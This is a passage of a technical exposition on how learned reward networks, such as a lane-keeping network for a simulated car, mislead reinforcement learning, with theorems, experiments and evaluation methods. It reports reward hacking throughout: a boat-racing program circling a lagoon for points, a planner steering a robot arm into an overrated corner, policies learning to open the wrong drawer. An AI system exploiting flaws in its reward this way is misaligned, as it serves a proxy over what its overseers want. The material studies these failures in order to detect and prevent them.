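Kazantzidis and colleagues' results don't carry over directly, because their car does not practise. At each decision point, it uses the world model to predict the outcomes of many possible action sequences, adds up the predicted rewards for each, and carries out the start of the sequence with the highest total. A bad result can therefore come from the world model as well as from the reward. But Kazantzidis and colleagues tested changes that Hilleli and El-Yaniv left out. The track layout differed in every episode, and some tests also changed the colours. The car still did well when either the grass or the road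 had a new colour, but much worse when both did. They think the reward model had probably learned to link grey with "stay here" and green with "avoid".

They also varied the quality of the feedback while keeping its quantity fixed. They used reward models trained on 500 comparisons, in which a person watched two short clips and said which was better. Among the comparisons where the car stayed on the road in both clips, they randomly changed 60 per cent of the answers. Driving got significantly worse with the models trained on preferences alone, but only a little worse with a model that had also learned from people's statements about whether each clip was safe. That model's training target was 1 for a safe clip over an unsafe one, but only 0.75 for the preferred clip when both were safe, so the wrong answers had less influence.

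## Why do reward errors in unseen states mislead reinforcement learning?

Kazantzidis and colleagues changed people's answers at random, but a reward network's mistakes usually follow a pattern because it gives the same image the same wrong score every time. Random mistakes mostly slow reinforcement learning down, while repeated ones can give the program a different goal, because it practises for days and can find the places that the network scores too high.

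### Random errors mostly cost time

Suppose the true reward is +1 in the lane and −1 elsewhere, and each reward has a probability e of flipping its sign before the program receives it. The average reward is (1 − e) × 1 + e × (−1) = 1 − 2e in the lane and −(1 − 2e) outside it, so the gap between good and bad states shrinks from 2 to 2(1 − 2e). If the networks made their errors in this random way, the gap would be 1.88 for the one with 97 per cent accuracy and 0.64 for the one with 66 per cent.

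When rewards of +1 and −1 are flipped at an error rate e, every policy's average return shrinks by the same factor, 1 − 2e, so the best policy stays the best as long as e is below one half. But the gaps between policies also shrink, which makes the best one harder to identify. In *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, Wang, Liu and Li (2018) correct for the noise by dividing each reward by 1 − 2e, which makes its average equal to the true reward. They prove that Q-learning on the corrected rewards converges to the optimal policy when the number of states is finite. Their upper limit on the experience needed grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2e)², a factor of 1.13 at an error rate of 3 per cent and 9.8 at 34 per cent. If that limit carried over to the steering system, an error rate of 34 per cent might turn the four days of practice into forty.

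The delay can matter a lot when the amount of practice is fixed. When a tenth of the rewards were wrong, Wang and colleagues' correction raised a standard algorithm's average score on five Atari games by 84.6 per cent.

Random mistakes by the instructor are a smaller problem. The network learns the average label, so an instructor who presses the wrong button 3 per cent of the time teaches it to output 0.94 instead of 1. With enough labels, the mistakes average out before the car starts practising.

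All of this assumes two reward levels and the same flip rate everywhere. With more levels, random noise can change which policy is best, as *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) points out. For example, the reward might be 1 in the middle of the lane, 0 on the line and −1 outside. If noise turns 0 into 1 nine times in ten and turns 1 into 0 half the time, the line averages 0.9 and the middle only 0.5, so the program would learn to drive on the line.

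### A mistake the car can settle in

Now suppose the car is on the hard shoulder, which the instructor would call bad. The labels contain few images of it, and the network wrongly outputs +0.2 there. To reach the right lane, the car must first spend five steps on road that the network correctly scores at −1. After that it collects +1 for ever. With a discount factor of 0.9, the two options have these learned returns:

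leave: −(1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.656) + 0.590 × 10 ≈ 1.81

stay: 0.2 × 10 = 2

The car therefore stays, because the learned return is 2 for staying and 1.81 for leaving. By the instructor's standard, staying is worth −10 and leaving is still worth 1.81, so the car loses almost 12 points of true return to gain 0.19 points of learned return. The learning algorithm has made no error, and more practice won't help, because staying does have the higher learned return.

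The same calculation gives a general threshold. If the lane is k steps away, leaving is worth (2γᵏ − 1)/(1 − γ), while staying at a reward of x per step is worth x/(1 − γ). The car therefore stays whenever x is above 2γᵏ − 1. The table shows this threshold for two discount factors.

| Steps needed to reach the lane | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| 10 | −0.30 | 0.81 |
| 20 | −0.76 | 0.64 |

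Hilleli and El-Yaniv's program took about ten steps per second, so 20 steps is two seconds, a plausible time for moving back across the road. At their discount factor of 0.9, a car 20 steps from its lane would stay anywhere the network scores above −0.76. A score of −0.7 for the shoulder, instead of −1, would therefore be enough to keep the car there, and an error of that size is quite possible for images unlike any in the training data. A higher discount factor protects against these mild errors, but not against a false positive close to +1.

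A car cannot keep collecting reward from every false positive. At a constant 50 km/h, it crosses a misjudged patch a few metres long in a fraction of a second. Hilleli and El-Yaniv also restarted the game whenever the car stopped or faced the wrong way, so it could not collect rewards while wedged against a barrier. The risky errors are those that extend along the road, as when the network scores a verge or a neighbouring lane too high for hundreds of metres. Hilleli and El-Yaniv do not describe where the car trained on the 66 per cent network spent its time, so we cannot tell whether it settled in such an area.

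Underrating a state usually does less harm than overrating one. If the network scores the correct lane at −1 on a single bend, the car may swerve there, but it has the rest of the lane to drive in. Maximising a reward steers the program towards overrated states and away from underrated ones, so overrated states can dominate the final drives even if both errors are equally common in the test data.

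*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies this kind of error in general. It distinguishes the true reward from the observed reward and lets the difference between them vary by state. One of its examples is a boat-racing program that Amodei and Clark trained in 2016. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets repeatedly, which earned it a high score while it lost every race.

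Without any knowledge of where the reward is wrong, no learning method can do well in the worst case. Everitt and colleagues prove this by pairing every possible world with one in which the good states are bad and the errors are reversed too. The program receives the same rewards in both worlds, so any behaviour that does well in one does badly in the other.

One theorem shows that wrong rewards in a few states can be enough to mislead a program. Suppose 100 states might have a wrong reward, at most two actually do, and the program can go to any state and remain there. In the worst case, it settles in a state with a falsely high reward and loses 0.99 of a possible 1 in true reward per step. A program that treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true one can lose just as much, because it cannot check which states have wrong rewards. The theorem overstates the danger for driving,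 because a car cannot move directly to any state, but it shows why the share of states with errors is a poor guide to the damage.

### How a 1 per cent error becomes a 100 per cent error

A test error is an average over the test data, in which each state counts according to how often it occurs there. A trained car visits states in different proportions. Let D(s) be the share of the test data in state s, D_π(s) the share of time that a policy π spends there, and err(s) the network's error in that state. Then

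policy's error = Σ D_π(s) err(s) = Σ [D_π(s)/D(s)] × D(s) err(s) ≤ (largest D_π(s)/D(s)) × test error

The policy's error is at most the test error multiplied by the largest ratio between how often the policy visits a state and how often that state appears in the test set. Suppose 1 per cent of the test images show the hard shoulder, and the network gets all of those wrong and every other image right, so its test error is 1 per cent. If the car spends a tenth of its time on the shoulder, the error rises to 10 per cent. If it stays there, the error is 100 per cent, which is the limit for a ratio of 100. If no test image shows the shoulder and the car drives there, the ratio is infinite and the test error gives no limit.

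It takes one more step to get from reward errors to bad driving. The trained policy has at least as high a learned return as the truly best policy, since otherwise training would have preferred the best one. So if the trained policy is really worse, the network must have overrated it, underrated the best policy, or both. When errors are average absolute differences between learned and true reward, this gives

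loss of true return ≤ (error on the best policy's states + error on the trained policy's states)/(1 − γ)

Labels therefore need to cover both the driving the instructor wants and the bad driving that the program might misclassify as good. Hilleli and El-Yaniv's imitation policy probably covered the desired driving well, but covered the misleading bad driving less well in states it rarely visited.

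The largest ratio is a pessimistic measure because one rare state can determine it. Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, prove a related limit that uses all the ratios. They consider a planner that generates a number of possible action sequences and picks among them by learned reward. The gap between the gain it expects and the gain it gets is at most

σ × s

where σ is the standard deviation of the network's error across the possible plans, and s is the root-mean-square value of (ratio − 1). If the planner treats all plans alike, s is 0. If it picks a single plan out of 256, s is about 16. An error shared by every plan has no effect, since σ is then 0: a network that scores everything 0.3 too high still ranks the plans correctly. What matters is whether it overrates some of the available options more than others.

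### When does a low test error guarantee good driving?

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) uses the term *error-regret mismatch* for cases where a reward model has low error on its data but still produces a policy with high regret. The paper examines which data rule this out.

Their test error is the average absolute difference between learned and true reward, divided by the range of the true reward. For a lane network with outputs near +1 or −1, that is roughly the share of misjudged frames, so the 97 per cent network has an error of about 0.03. They scale regret to run from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst:

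regret = (best return − policy's return)/(best return − worst return)

They then fix an error limit ε and a regret limit L. A data distribution is *safe* if every learned reward with a test error of at most ε leads to a policy with regret below L, assuming that training finds an optimal policy for the learned reward. The distribution is therefore unsafe if even one possible reward function meets the error limit but leads to regret of L or more, however unlikely a real network is to learn that function.

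The good news is that a low enough test error does guarantee low regret, provided every combination of state and action has some chance of appearing in the data. As the error shrinks towards zero, the learned reward has to approach the true one everywhere, and eventually the two have the same best policies. In a summary on the forum LessWrong, Lukas Fluri (2025) gives the error that suffices:

ε < (1 − γ)/√2 × (range of returns/range of rewards) × D_min × L

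D_min is the share of the data that belongs to the rarest combination of state and action. In the lane task, rewards range from −1 to 1 and returns from about −10 to 10, so with γ = 0.9 the limit on the test error is about 0.71 × D_min × L. If the rarest combination makes up one part in 30,000 of the data, the weight of a single label in the instructor's hour, then keeping the regret below L = 0.1 requires a test error below 0.0000024. The 97 per cent network's error is more than 12,000 times that limit. Misjudging even one of its roughly 6,000 held-out frames would give an error about 70 times the limit. Fluri and colleagues prove that the limit is tight up to a factor of √2, so a better proof could not relax it much.

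The problem is worse with real images because far more than 30,000 different ones can occur on a road. The rarest has a frequency close to zero, so the guarantee requires an error close to zero too.

For any fixed error limit ε, some data distributions permit high regret. Fluri and colleagues show that a distribution is unsafe in this way if some bad policy visits only states and actions that together make up less than ε of the data. The proof constructs a learned reward that is very high along the bad policy's route and correct everywhere else. Suppose ε is 0.03 and driving along the shoulder, including the way there, accounts for 1 per cent of the data. A network that outputs +3 on that route, where it is wrong by 4, and is correct elsewhere has a test error of 2 per cent, because the error is measured relative to the reward's range of 2. This is within the limit, but the policy that maximises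 the learned reward drives on the shoulder.

Hilleli and El-Yaniv's network cannot output +3, because the tanh function caps its output at 1. A false positive can therefore match the reward for the correct lane but hardly exceed it. The cap gives limited protection, though, because in the earlier example a reward of only +0.2 was enough to keep a car on the shoulder once it was there.

No data distribution is safe if there are at least 1/ε bad policies, where ε is the error limit, and no two of them share a combination of state and action. Their shares of the data add up to at most 1, so at least one policy gets no more than ε. With an error limit of 3 per cent, it would take 34 such policies. The condition is plausible for Fluri's example of a chatbot that can phrase a harmful answer in a huge number of styles. It cannot hold in the steering game at that error limit, because all policies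 start from the same place with only three keys, so at most three of them can avoid sharing a first move.

### Does it help to stay close to a known policy?

A common precaution is *regularisation*, which here means subtracting from the return a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from a reference policy, such as the imitation policy. If the car stays near driving that the labels cover, the frequency ratios stay small.

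Fluri and colleagues prove that if the data cover every state and action and the test error is low enough, the regularised policy has lower regret than the reference policy, unless the reference was already the best policy once the penalty is counted. This guarantees only that training improves on the starting point. They also prove that a data distribution is still unsafe if the worst policy's states and actions make up less than ε/(1 + C) of the data, where C depends on the task and the penalty. Regularisation can therefore shrink the set of unsafe distributions but not eliminate it. They reach a similar conclusion for the usual method of training chatbots on human comparisons, which includes such a penalty.

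This negative result seems to matter less for a network with capped outputs. The theorem allows a learned reward large enough to outweigh the penalty. With rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.9, no two returns differ by more than 20, so a policy whose penalty exceeds the reference policy's by more than 20 can never be optimal. A strong penalty would therefore keep the car near its reference policy. Hilleli and El-Yaniv's system had no such penalty. If it had, the reference policy would have been a driver that ignores lane markings, and a penalty strong enough to rule out driving on the shoulder might also have prevented the car from learning to keep to a lane.

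### What the worst case leaves open

These theorems don't establish how often a real network makes the fatal mistake. In his summary, Fluri expects deep learning to do better than the worst case and calls the results "weak evidence" about current methods.

An ordinary network would probably not learn a reward function like the one in the proof, which is correct everywhere except along one bad route. A network that has learned to find lane markings in thousands of images will probably also score an unlabelled shoulder low, because the car is on the wrong side of the line there too. But a network that has learned the scenery beside the lane could be wrong along a whole road without any unlikely coincidence.

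The theorems also assume perfect optimisation. Hilleli and El-Yaniv's program had limited practice, so it may never have found some of the false positives within its reach. With a faster simulator or a better algorithm, it would search more thoroughly and could find more of them, so the car could end up driving worse with the same reward network.

So the theorems rule out one inference, from a low test error to safe driving, and leave the typical case to experiments.

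### Harder search, worse results

When training maximises a learned reward too aggressively, the result is usually called *over-optimisation*. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on training language models, describes it as the reward model's score rising while the actual quality eventually falls. Recent experiments have measured the effect in robots.

Bakshi and Bose studied planners in simulated control tasks, such as opening a drawer with a robot arm. At every step, the planner makes 256 plans by adding random changes to the actions of an imitation policy, then tests each plan for 20 steps in an exact simulator. It scores the plans with a learned reward and carries out the first action of their weighted average. A gentle search weights the plans almost equally, while a hard search gives almost all the weight to the plans with the highest scores.

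With the true reward, hard search raised the return from the imitation policy's 898 to 1,090. The table shows the results with rewards learned from either a program's or a person's comparisons of pairs of short clips. Accuracy is the share of held-out comparisons that the reward model got right.

| Source of the learned reward | Accuracy | True return, gentle search | True return, hard search | Drawer opened, hard search |
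|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 comparisons by a program | 88% | 707 | 504 | 11 of 20 runs |
| Same comparisons, camera images as input | 87% | 791 | 283 | 1 of 10 runs |
| 300 comparisons by a person | 97% | 851 | 216 | 0 of 20 runs |

The imitation policy opened the drawer every time without planning. The most accurate reward model produced the worst result. Its accuracy was 97 per cent, the same as that of Hilleli and El-Yaniv's network.

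Bakshi and Bose trace this to 55 pairs of clips in which the person could not tell which was better, not to the person's mistakes, of which there were hardly any. When they ranked all 300 pairs by true return, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. When they kept only the pairs the person had decided, also ranked by true return, it never did. A planner chooses among variations on one plan, so it depends on the fine distinctions that the person could not make. A driving instructor's labels of "good" and "bad" have the same gap, since they rank a car in the lane above one outside it but do not rank two positions within the lane.

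With the program's comparisons, the score rose while the real result fell, as the textbook describes. The arm moved into a corner that the data had never covered and the reward model rated highly. With the person's comparisons, the score of the actual run fell as well. Bakshi and Bose think this happened because the planner kept choosing plans that looked good for a moment, then abandoning them at the next step, but they have not proven it.

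More labels helped in some tasks. With 2,000 comparisons labelled by a program, harder search began to help in the drawer task, but it still cut the return from 977 to 319 in a task where the arm slides a plate. In a window-opening task, search helped with every number of labels, although most of the states were outside the labelled data even before search. So a reward model can be accurate outside the labelled states, although leaving them is risky. These were simulated tasks with small networks and mostly 10 or 20 runs each, and a planner that searches again at every step may exploit errors faster than a Q-network that learns over days.

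### Rising success can hide the problem

Reinforcement learning itself produces a less obvious version of the effect. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a robot policy to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The reward came from Robometer, a large model that estimates the probability of success from camera frames and an instruction. Over five training runs, the success rate rose 10.2 percentage points from 17.2 per cent, but the rate at which the robot failed and opened the upper drawer instead rose 10.9 points from 14.1 per cent. When the reward came from the simulator's record of whether the task was complete, success rose 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures barely changed.

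Robometer did not even prefer the wrong drawer. Before training, it gave successes an average score of 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all attempts together 0.32. The low overall average came from the many attempts in which the robot achieved little. Luo and colleagues explain the result with a known formula for the best policy under a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The formula multiplies the original probability of each attempt by

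exp(r/β)

and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Here r is the learned reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. When training is gentle, an outcome becomes more common if its average reward is above the average of the attempts it can replace.

The published averages are enough for a rough calculation. The attempts that were neither successes nor wrong-drawer failures made up 68.7 per cent, and their average score must have been about 0.18. If every attempt had its group's average score and β were 0.5, successes would rise to 30 per cent and wrong-drawer failures to 23 per cent. Training actually produced 27 and 25. (The value of β is chosen to give about the right amount of change, so only the direction and the rough proportions count as agreement.)

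Luo and colleagues found that wrong-object failures grew with distance from the initial policy at every checkpoint, so gentler training through regularisation slowed the problem but did not remove it.

A lane network could fail in the same way. If it gave 0.9 to the correct lane, 0.7 to the lane beside it and −1 to everything else, it would rank every state correctly. But a program that starts mostly off the road or in the far lanes would at first learn to drive in both high-scoring lanes, so its average reward and its time in the correct lane would both rise. With enough practice, the car should move from the neighbouring lane to the correct one if it can cross quickly, but with a strong penalty or fewer days of practice, it might keep using both lanes.

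The effect also appeared on a physical robot arm. Luo and colleagues ran the simulation-trained policies on it without further training, with 120 attempts for each kind of reward. The initial policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3 per cent of attempts, the policies trained on task completion in 10 per cent and the policies trained on Robometer in 24.2 per cent. The success rate with Robometer also rose, from 10.8 to 17.5 per cent, so anyone looking only at that rate would have concluded that the reward was working.

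## How can one tell in advance whether a reward network will generalise?

The usual way to check a reward network before practice starts is to measure its accuracy on held-out labels. Hilleli and El-Yaniv also used this accuracy to decide when to stop labelling. The instructor continued until the network looked accurate enough on test data, so a result that overstated its accuracy could have ended the labelling too early.

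The researchers do not say how they chose the held-out fifth of the labels. If they drew it at random, each neighbour of a held-out frame, only 1.4 metres away, had an 80 per cent chance of being in the training data, so only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent of held-out frames would have no immediate neighbour there. A state consists of two images half a second apart, so it shares one image with the state five frames earlier and the other with the state five frames later. If they also built a state from every recorded frame, 96 per cent of the held-out states would share an image with a training state, and a network could do well by memorising images.

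A random split also makes the result look more precise than it is. If the car changes lanes about every five seconds, the 30,000 labelled frames contain only about 600 stretches of driving, and the 6,000 held-out frames are scattered over them. If the network gets each stretch either entirely right or entirely wrong, the margin of error on 97 per cent is about 1.4 percentage points, rather than the 0.4 that 6,000 independent frames would give.

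### Holding out drives, tracks and weather

The remedy is to hold out units of data larger than a single frame. What the held-out data share with the training data determines which kind of unseen state the test covers.

| Held-out data | What it tests | How a network could still pass without recognising lanes |
|---|---|---|
| Random frames | New frames, barely | Remembering near-copies |
| Whole drives, same road and policy | New frames | Recognising the scenery beside the lane |
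| Drives under another policy, same road | Newly reached states | Recognising the scenery, if the other policy also passes it |
| A whole track | New scenes (another road) | Using a cue that all the tracks share |
| One kind of weather | New scenes (another look) | Recognising landmarks that remain visible |

Holding out the last 12 minutes of an hour is better than drawing frames at random, but on a circuit the car passes the same bends on every lap, so the held-out frames still show places the network was trained on. If the same policy drives throughout, no split of its recordings can test how the network scores places that only a later policy will reach. To test this, the car could practise for half a day, and the instructor could then spend about ten minutes labelling a sample of the frames from that practice. This is probably the most useful split for reinforcement learning, because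 practice is certain to change the policy, whereas the road may stay the same.

Hilleli and El-Yaniv could not have held out a track for the lane reward, because only one of their three tracks had lane markings. Even with three suitable tracks, holding out one gives only one observation, so it would be better to train three networks and leave out a different track each time. Weather needs similar care, because if all the rainy recordings come from one track, a poor score on them could be due to the rain or to the track.

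Another check is to find which parts of the image affect the reward. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) did this with saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influence a network's output. In one small grid world, the true reward was 1 when the agent reached and covered a goal block. The map suggested that the network had learned a different rule, and the researchers worked out that it would reward the agent for going to an object that destroyed the goal, although the true reward for this was zero. In another altered world, a second goal block distorted the network's outputs but the resulting policy was still good, so a wrong rule does not always cause bad behaviour. In the lane task, a saliency map might expose a network that relies on a guard rail, much as Pomerleau inspected his steering network and found that it relied on the ditch.

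### Training a second policy on the frozen reward

Held-out labels test the reward network's scores one at a time, but training a driving policy involves days of searching for high scores. A *retraining test* also checks the effects of that search. Researchers freeze the reward network, train a new policy on it from scratch, and judge the resulting behaviour without relying on the network's scores.

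McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, ran such tests on reward networks that learn from comparisons of short clips. In this kind of training, the policy and the reward network develop together. The policy produces new behaviour, someone compares clips of it, the network learns from the comparisons, and the policy trains on the updated reward. Researchers usually report how well that policy performs. McKinney and colleagues instead trained new policies on the finished reward. A program with access to the true reward made the comparisons, so they could also score the new policies exactly.

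One of the tasks McKinney and colleagues used was HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. Every reward network learned from 2,000 comparisons, but the original policy practised for different lengths of time, up to 8 million steps. For each amount of practice, they trained ten reward networks, then five new policies per network. With more practice, the original policies got better but the new policies got worse. McKinney and colleagues suspect that the well-practised policies produced mostly good clips, so the networks learned little about how to get from bad running to good, which a new policy needs. If they are right, Hilleli and El-Yaniv were right to collect labels from a driver that wandered across all four lanes.

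The second task was a grid of 20 × 20 cells with two rooms, where the agent earns reward for staying in the inner one. The original policies mostly stayed there, so the comparisons provided little information about the outer room, and some networks mistakenly gave it high rewards. With a single reward network, some new policies did much better than the original and almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. With the average of five networks as the reward, every new policy did at least as well as the original. Five networks seldom make the same large mistake in the same place, so averaging reduces the mistakenly high rewards. The original policies performed about equally well with one network or five, so watching them would not have revealed the problem.

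These are simple tasks, and the HalfCheetah pattern did not recur in a smaller grid world. But Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, had already found a similar failure in a maze. They used inverse reinforcement learning to train two reward networks, each together with a policy. Those policies had returns of −5.4 and −5.1, about as good as the −5.2 of a policy trained on the true reward. New policies trained on the same two networks reached only −27 and −31.

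*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) tested rewards that its method had corrected, in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. New policies came close to the best possible performance in all three. In the glucose task, however, performance deteriorated when a policy trained for much longer than the policies used during the correction. The paper sensibly recommends keeping to the same amount of training, but this means that passing a test shows only that the reward works for policies trained for about as long as those in the test.

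Gleave and colleagues describe two ways a retraining test can mislead. A good reward can fail because the learning algorithm didn't find a good policy, and a bad reward can pass because the test never exposed the mistake. For example, a network might rank the correct lane first, the hard shoulder second and the neighbouring lane last. The car would keep to the correct lane throughout the test, but move onto the shoulder when roadworks closed its lane.

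Hilleli and El-Yaniv's car was also trained on a frozen reward network, but without an independent evaluator. Repeated runs would have been slow, since training five cars for four days each takes 20 days on one machine. The test could also be dangerous on a real road.

### Scoring drives that everyone would rank the same way

Knox and colleagues propose eight checks for hand-designed rewards, but most of the checks also apply to a reward network. Only the check for loopholes requires watching a trained car.

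| Check | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|
| Reward shaping | The reward encourages a way of driving instead of measuring outcomes, with no proof that this is harmless |
| Preference order | People agree that one drive is better, but the other has the higher return |
| Risk tolerance | The reward favours driving at a crash rate that people would reject |
| Loopholes | Trained cars repeatedly do something undesirable that the reward encourages |
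| Missing attributes | The reward leaves out an outcome that people care about |
| Redundant attributes | The reward counts the same outcome twice |
| Trial and error | Designers adjusted the reward until the trained car behaved well |
| Incomplete description | A publication omits the reward, the discount factor, the length of a step or the conditions that end a drive |

Failing one of the first four shows a flaw in the reward. The other four are warnings. (Only one of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues examined closely gave a complete description.)

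The risk-tolerance check looks for the crash rate at which a reward function is indifferent between driving and staying parked. Suppose a car earns 1 point per kilometre and loses 50 for a crash, and the trip is 10 kilometres long. A successful trip is worth 10, a trip that ends in a crash halfway is worth 5 − 50 = −45, and staying parked is worth 0. If p is the probability of success, the reward is indifferent when

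10p − 45(1 − p) = 0

so p/(1 − p) = 4.5, which means 4.5 successful trips for every crash. Each crash also comes with half a trip, so the car covers (4.5 + 0.5) × 10 = 50 kilometres per crash. This reward would therefore favour driving over parking for any car that crashes less than once every 50 kilometres. With 1 point per kilometre, the answer always equals the crash penalty, so demanding 500,000 kilometres between crashes takes a penalty of 500,000. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that a penalty that large could teach a beginner never to move. They suggest starting with a good policy, or raising the penalty gradually to its true value.

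The preference check exposes a problem with the lane reward, even for a network that reproduces every label. At ten frames per second, a car that spends ten minutes in the neighbouring lane without incident has an undiscounted return of −6,000. A car that keeps to the correct lane for the same ten minutes, but hits a barrier once a minute and needs five seconds to get back each time, has a return of 5,500 − 500 = 5,000. Most people would rather be in the first car. Better generalisation cannot fix this, because the instructor only labelled the lane, so anyone who reuses the lane reward also needs something like the safety network.

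To test a suspected loophole, Knox and colleagues suggest comparing a drive that contains the bad behaviour with the same drive minimally changed to remove it. In a simulator, someone could stage both drives and add up the network's scores for each within an hour. If the drive with the bad behaviour has the higher total, the loophole is probably real.

These tests cover only the drives that someone thought of. Knox and colleagues warn that they see no way to evaluate a learned reward fully without already knowing the true objective, which nobody has written down for driving. They consider blind trust in a learned reward especially unacceptable where safety is at stake, and they offer their checks as a partial evaluation.

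### Measuring the distance to the true reward

In a benchmark the true reward is known, so one can compare a network with it directly. Subtracting one from the other would be misleading, because different rewards can lead to the same driving. Doubling every reward changes no decision, and neither does adding 5 to each in an endless task. *Potential shaping* also changes no decision. It adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where γ is the discount factor and Φ is any bounded score for states. Along a drive, the discounted additions cancel except for the starting state's score, which no action can change.

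Gleave and colleagues devised a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) that disregards all three differences. It first removes any shaping from both rewards:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here a is the action, and E is the average over states S and S′ and actions A drawn independently at random. EPIC then takes the correlation ρ between the two corrected rewards over a chosen set of transitions, the *coverage distribution*, and converts it into a distance:

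distance = √((1 − ρ)/2)

Equivalent rewards have distance 0, unrelated ones 0.71 and opposite ones 1.

Hilleli and El-Yaniv's reward depends only on the current state, so most of the correction cancels, leaving γ × (reward in s′ − average reward). EPIC then measures how well the network's scores correlate with the instructor's. This is already more informative than accuracy, because the two imaginary networks discussed earlier, which both had 66 per cent accuracy but rewarded lane keeping very differently, have EPIC distances of 0.56 and 0.69. A network that misjudges 3 per cent of good frames and 3 per cent of bad ones has a distance of 0.19.

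Gleave and colleagues also prove that a small distance limits the regret:

regret ≤ 16K × ‖R‖/(1 − γ) × distance

‖R‖ is the typical size of the true reward, which is 1 in the lane task. K is the largest ratio between how often an optimal policy for either reward makes a transition and how often that transition appears in the coverage distribution. Even in the best case, where K is 1, a distance of 0.19 gives a limit on regret of about 31. The best and worst possible returns are only 20 apart, so this limit guarantees nothing. *Error-regret mismatch* can therefore also occur when the distance is fairly small. *STARC* (2023) proves that no distance of EPIC's type is sound, meaning that none can guarantee low regret relative to the range of possible returns.

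The choice of coverage distribution matters just as much. To show this, Gleave and colleagues designed a reward for their maze called Mirage. It equals the true reward everywhere except near one remote spot, where it is higher than at the real goal. On an expert's routes, its distance from the true reward was 0.00005. On random movements, the distance was 0.017, still lower than for any of the learned rewards. Only a mixture of expert and random behaviour, which went round the wall and then strayed, gave a large distance, 0.40. A policy trained on Mirage had a return of −30, compared with −5 for one trained on the true reward. For the other rewards, a low distance predicted good policies, even after the researchers moved the wall.

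Outside benchmarks, nobody has the true reward to compare a network with. Gleave and colleagues suggest using a stand-in for it, trained on a much larger set of human judgements. They also suggest comparing many networks trained by different methods or on different data, since a large group that agrees is more likely to be right. Agreement is weaker evidence when all the networks were trained on data from the same road, because they may share a mistake.

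EPIC can also be unreliable for rewards that depend on two successive states, such as a penalty for a sudden swerve. Its correction pairs states at random, so the network has to score jumps that no car could make, and those scores may be meaningless. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, addressed this with DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), which uses a model of the environment to choose next states that are at least roughly possible. In a simulated robot-arm task, EPIC placed a network trained on comparisons slightly nearer the true reward than one trained on reward values (0.165 against 0.182, measured on random movements). DARD correctly ranked the second network as nearer, since policies trained on it had an average return of 82, against 33 for the first.

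DARD needs a good model of the environment's dynamics, and Wulfe and colleagues tested it on measurements such as positions, not on camera images. They also found it unreliable where all the nearby transitions have almost the same reward. This is true of the lane task, because pressing left instead of right for a tenth of a second hardly moves the car. EPIC would be the better choice for Hilleli and El-Yaniv's network, because its reward depends on only one state and so is never computed for a physically impossible transition.

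### An accurate reward can still teach slowly

Even perfect accuracy does not guarantee efficient learning. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, point out that accuracy, which in their work is the share of pairs of answers ranked correctly, ignores how far apart the scores are. They therefore also measure *reward variance*, the average squared deviation of the reward across the outputs a policy is likely to produce. If all of those outputs get nearly the same reward, the policy has little reason to change. They prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to

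variance^(−1/3)

so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times longer.

Their evidence comes from language models. They trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on several rewards, using another reward model instead of human judgement to define the true reward. One reward ranked every pair correctly, but its scores were deliberately squeezed together, to a variance of 0.11. Training on it raised the true reward more slowly than training on less accurate rewards, including one with a variance of 0.63 that ranked only 66 per cent of pairs correctly. Across the six reward models compared, variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the improvement after one pass through the data. Accuracy on the policy's own outputs had a correlation of −0.28, partly because of the squeezed reward. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

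Accuracy still matters later in training, because inaccurate rewards are more prone to reward hacking. It also matters which answers one measures it on. A reward model trained only on answers from sources other than the policy ranked 76 per cent of such answers correctly, but only 59 per cent of the policy's own. Razin and colleagues found that policies learned poorly from models with this pattern and that these models tended to cause reward hacking, which is another reason to label states from the car's current policy.

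The theorems concern a different kind of learning algorithm from Hilleli and El-Yaniv's, so their numbers do not apply to driving, but one extreme case is still relevant. A car that starts on the grass and never reaches the road by chance gets −1 whatever it does, so it cannot learn anything from even a perfect lane network. The imitation policy was in a much better position. Its average reward of −0.45 implies a variance of about 0.8 across frames, out of a maximum of 1, if the network's outputs are close to +1 or −1. The same network could still be of little use to a car with a different starting policy.

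## Can the instructor judge dangerous states before the car reaches them?

Hilleli and El-Yaniv's instructor could label only what she saw happen, so someone had to drive off the road on purpose to collect dangerous examples for the safety network. This is harmless in a game but not in a real car.

A modest improvement is for the instructor to keep labelling while the car practises, so that she sees new mistakes soon after they appear. A more ambitious one is to have her judge simulated drives generated by a world model.

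### Labelling while the policy changes

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained the policy and the reward network together, an approach McKinney and colleagues later examined. A person chose the better of two clips of the policy's recent behaviour, each one or two seconds long. In the simulated robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons were made at the start, using clips from an untrained policy. The rate of comparisons then fell gradually, halving over the first 2 million frames.

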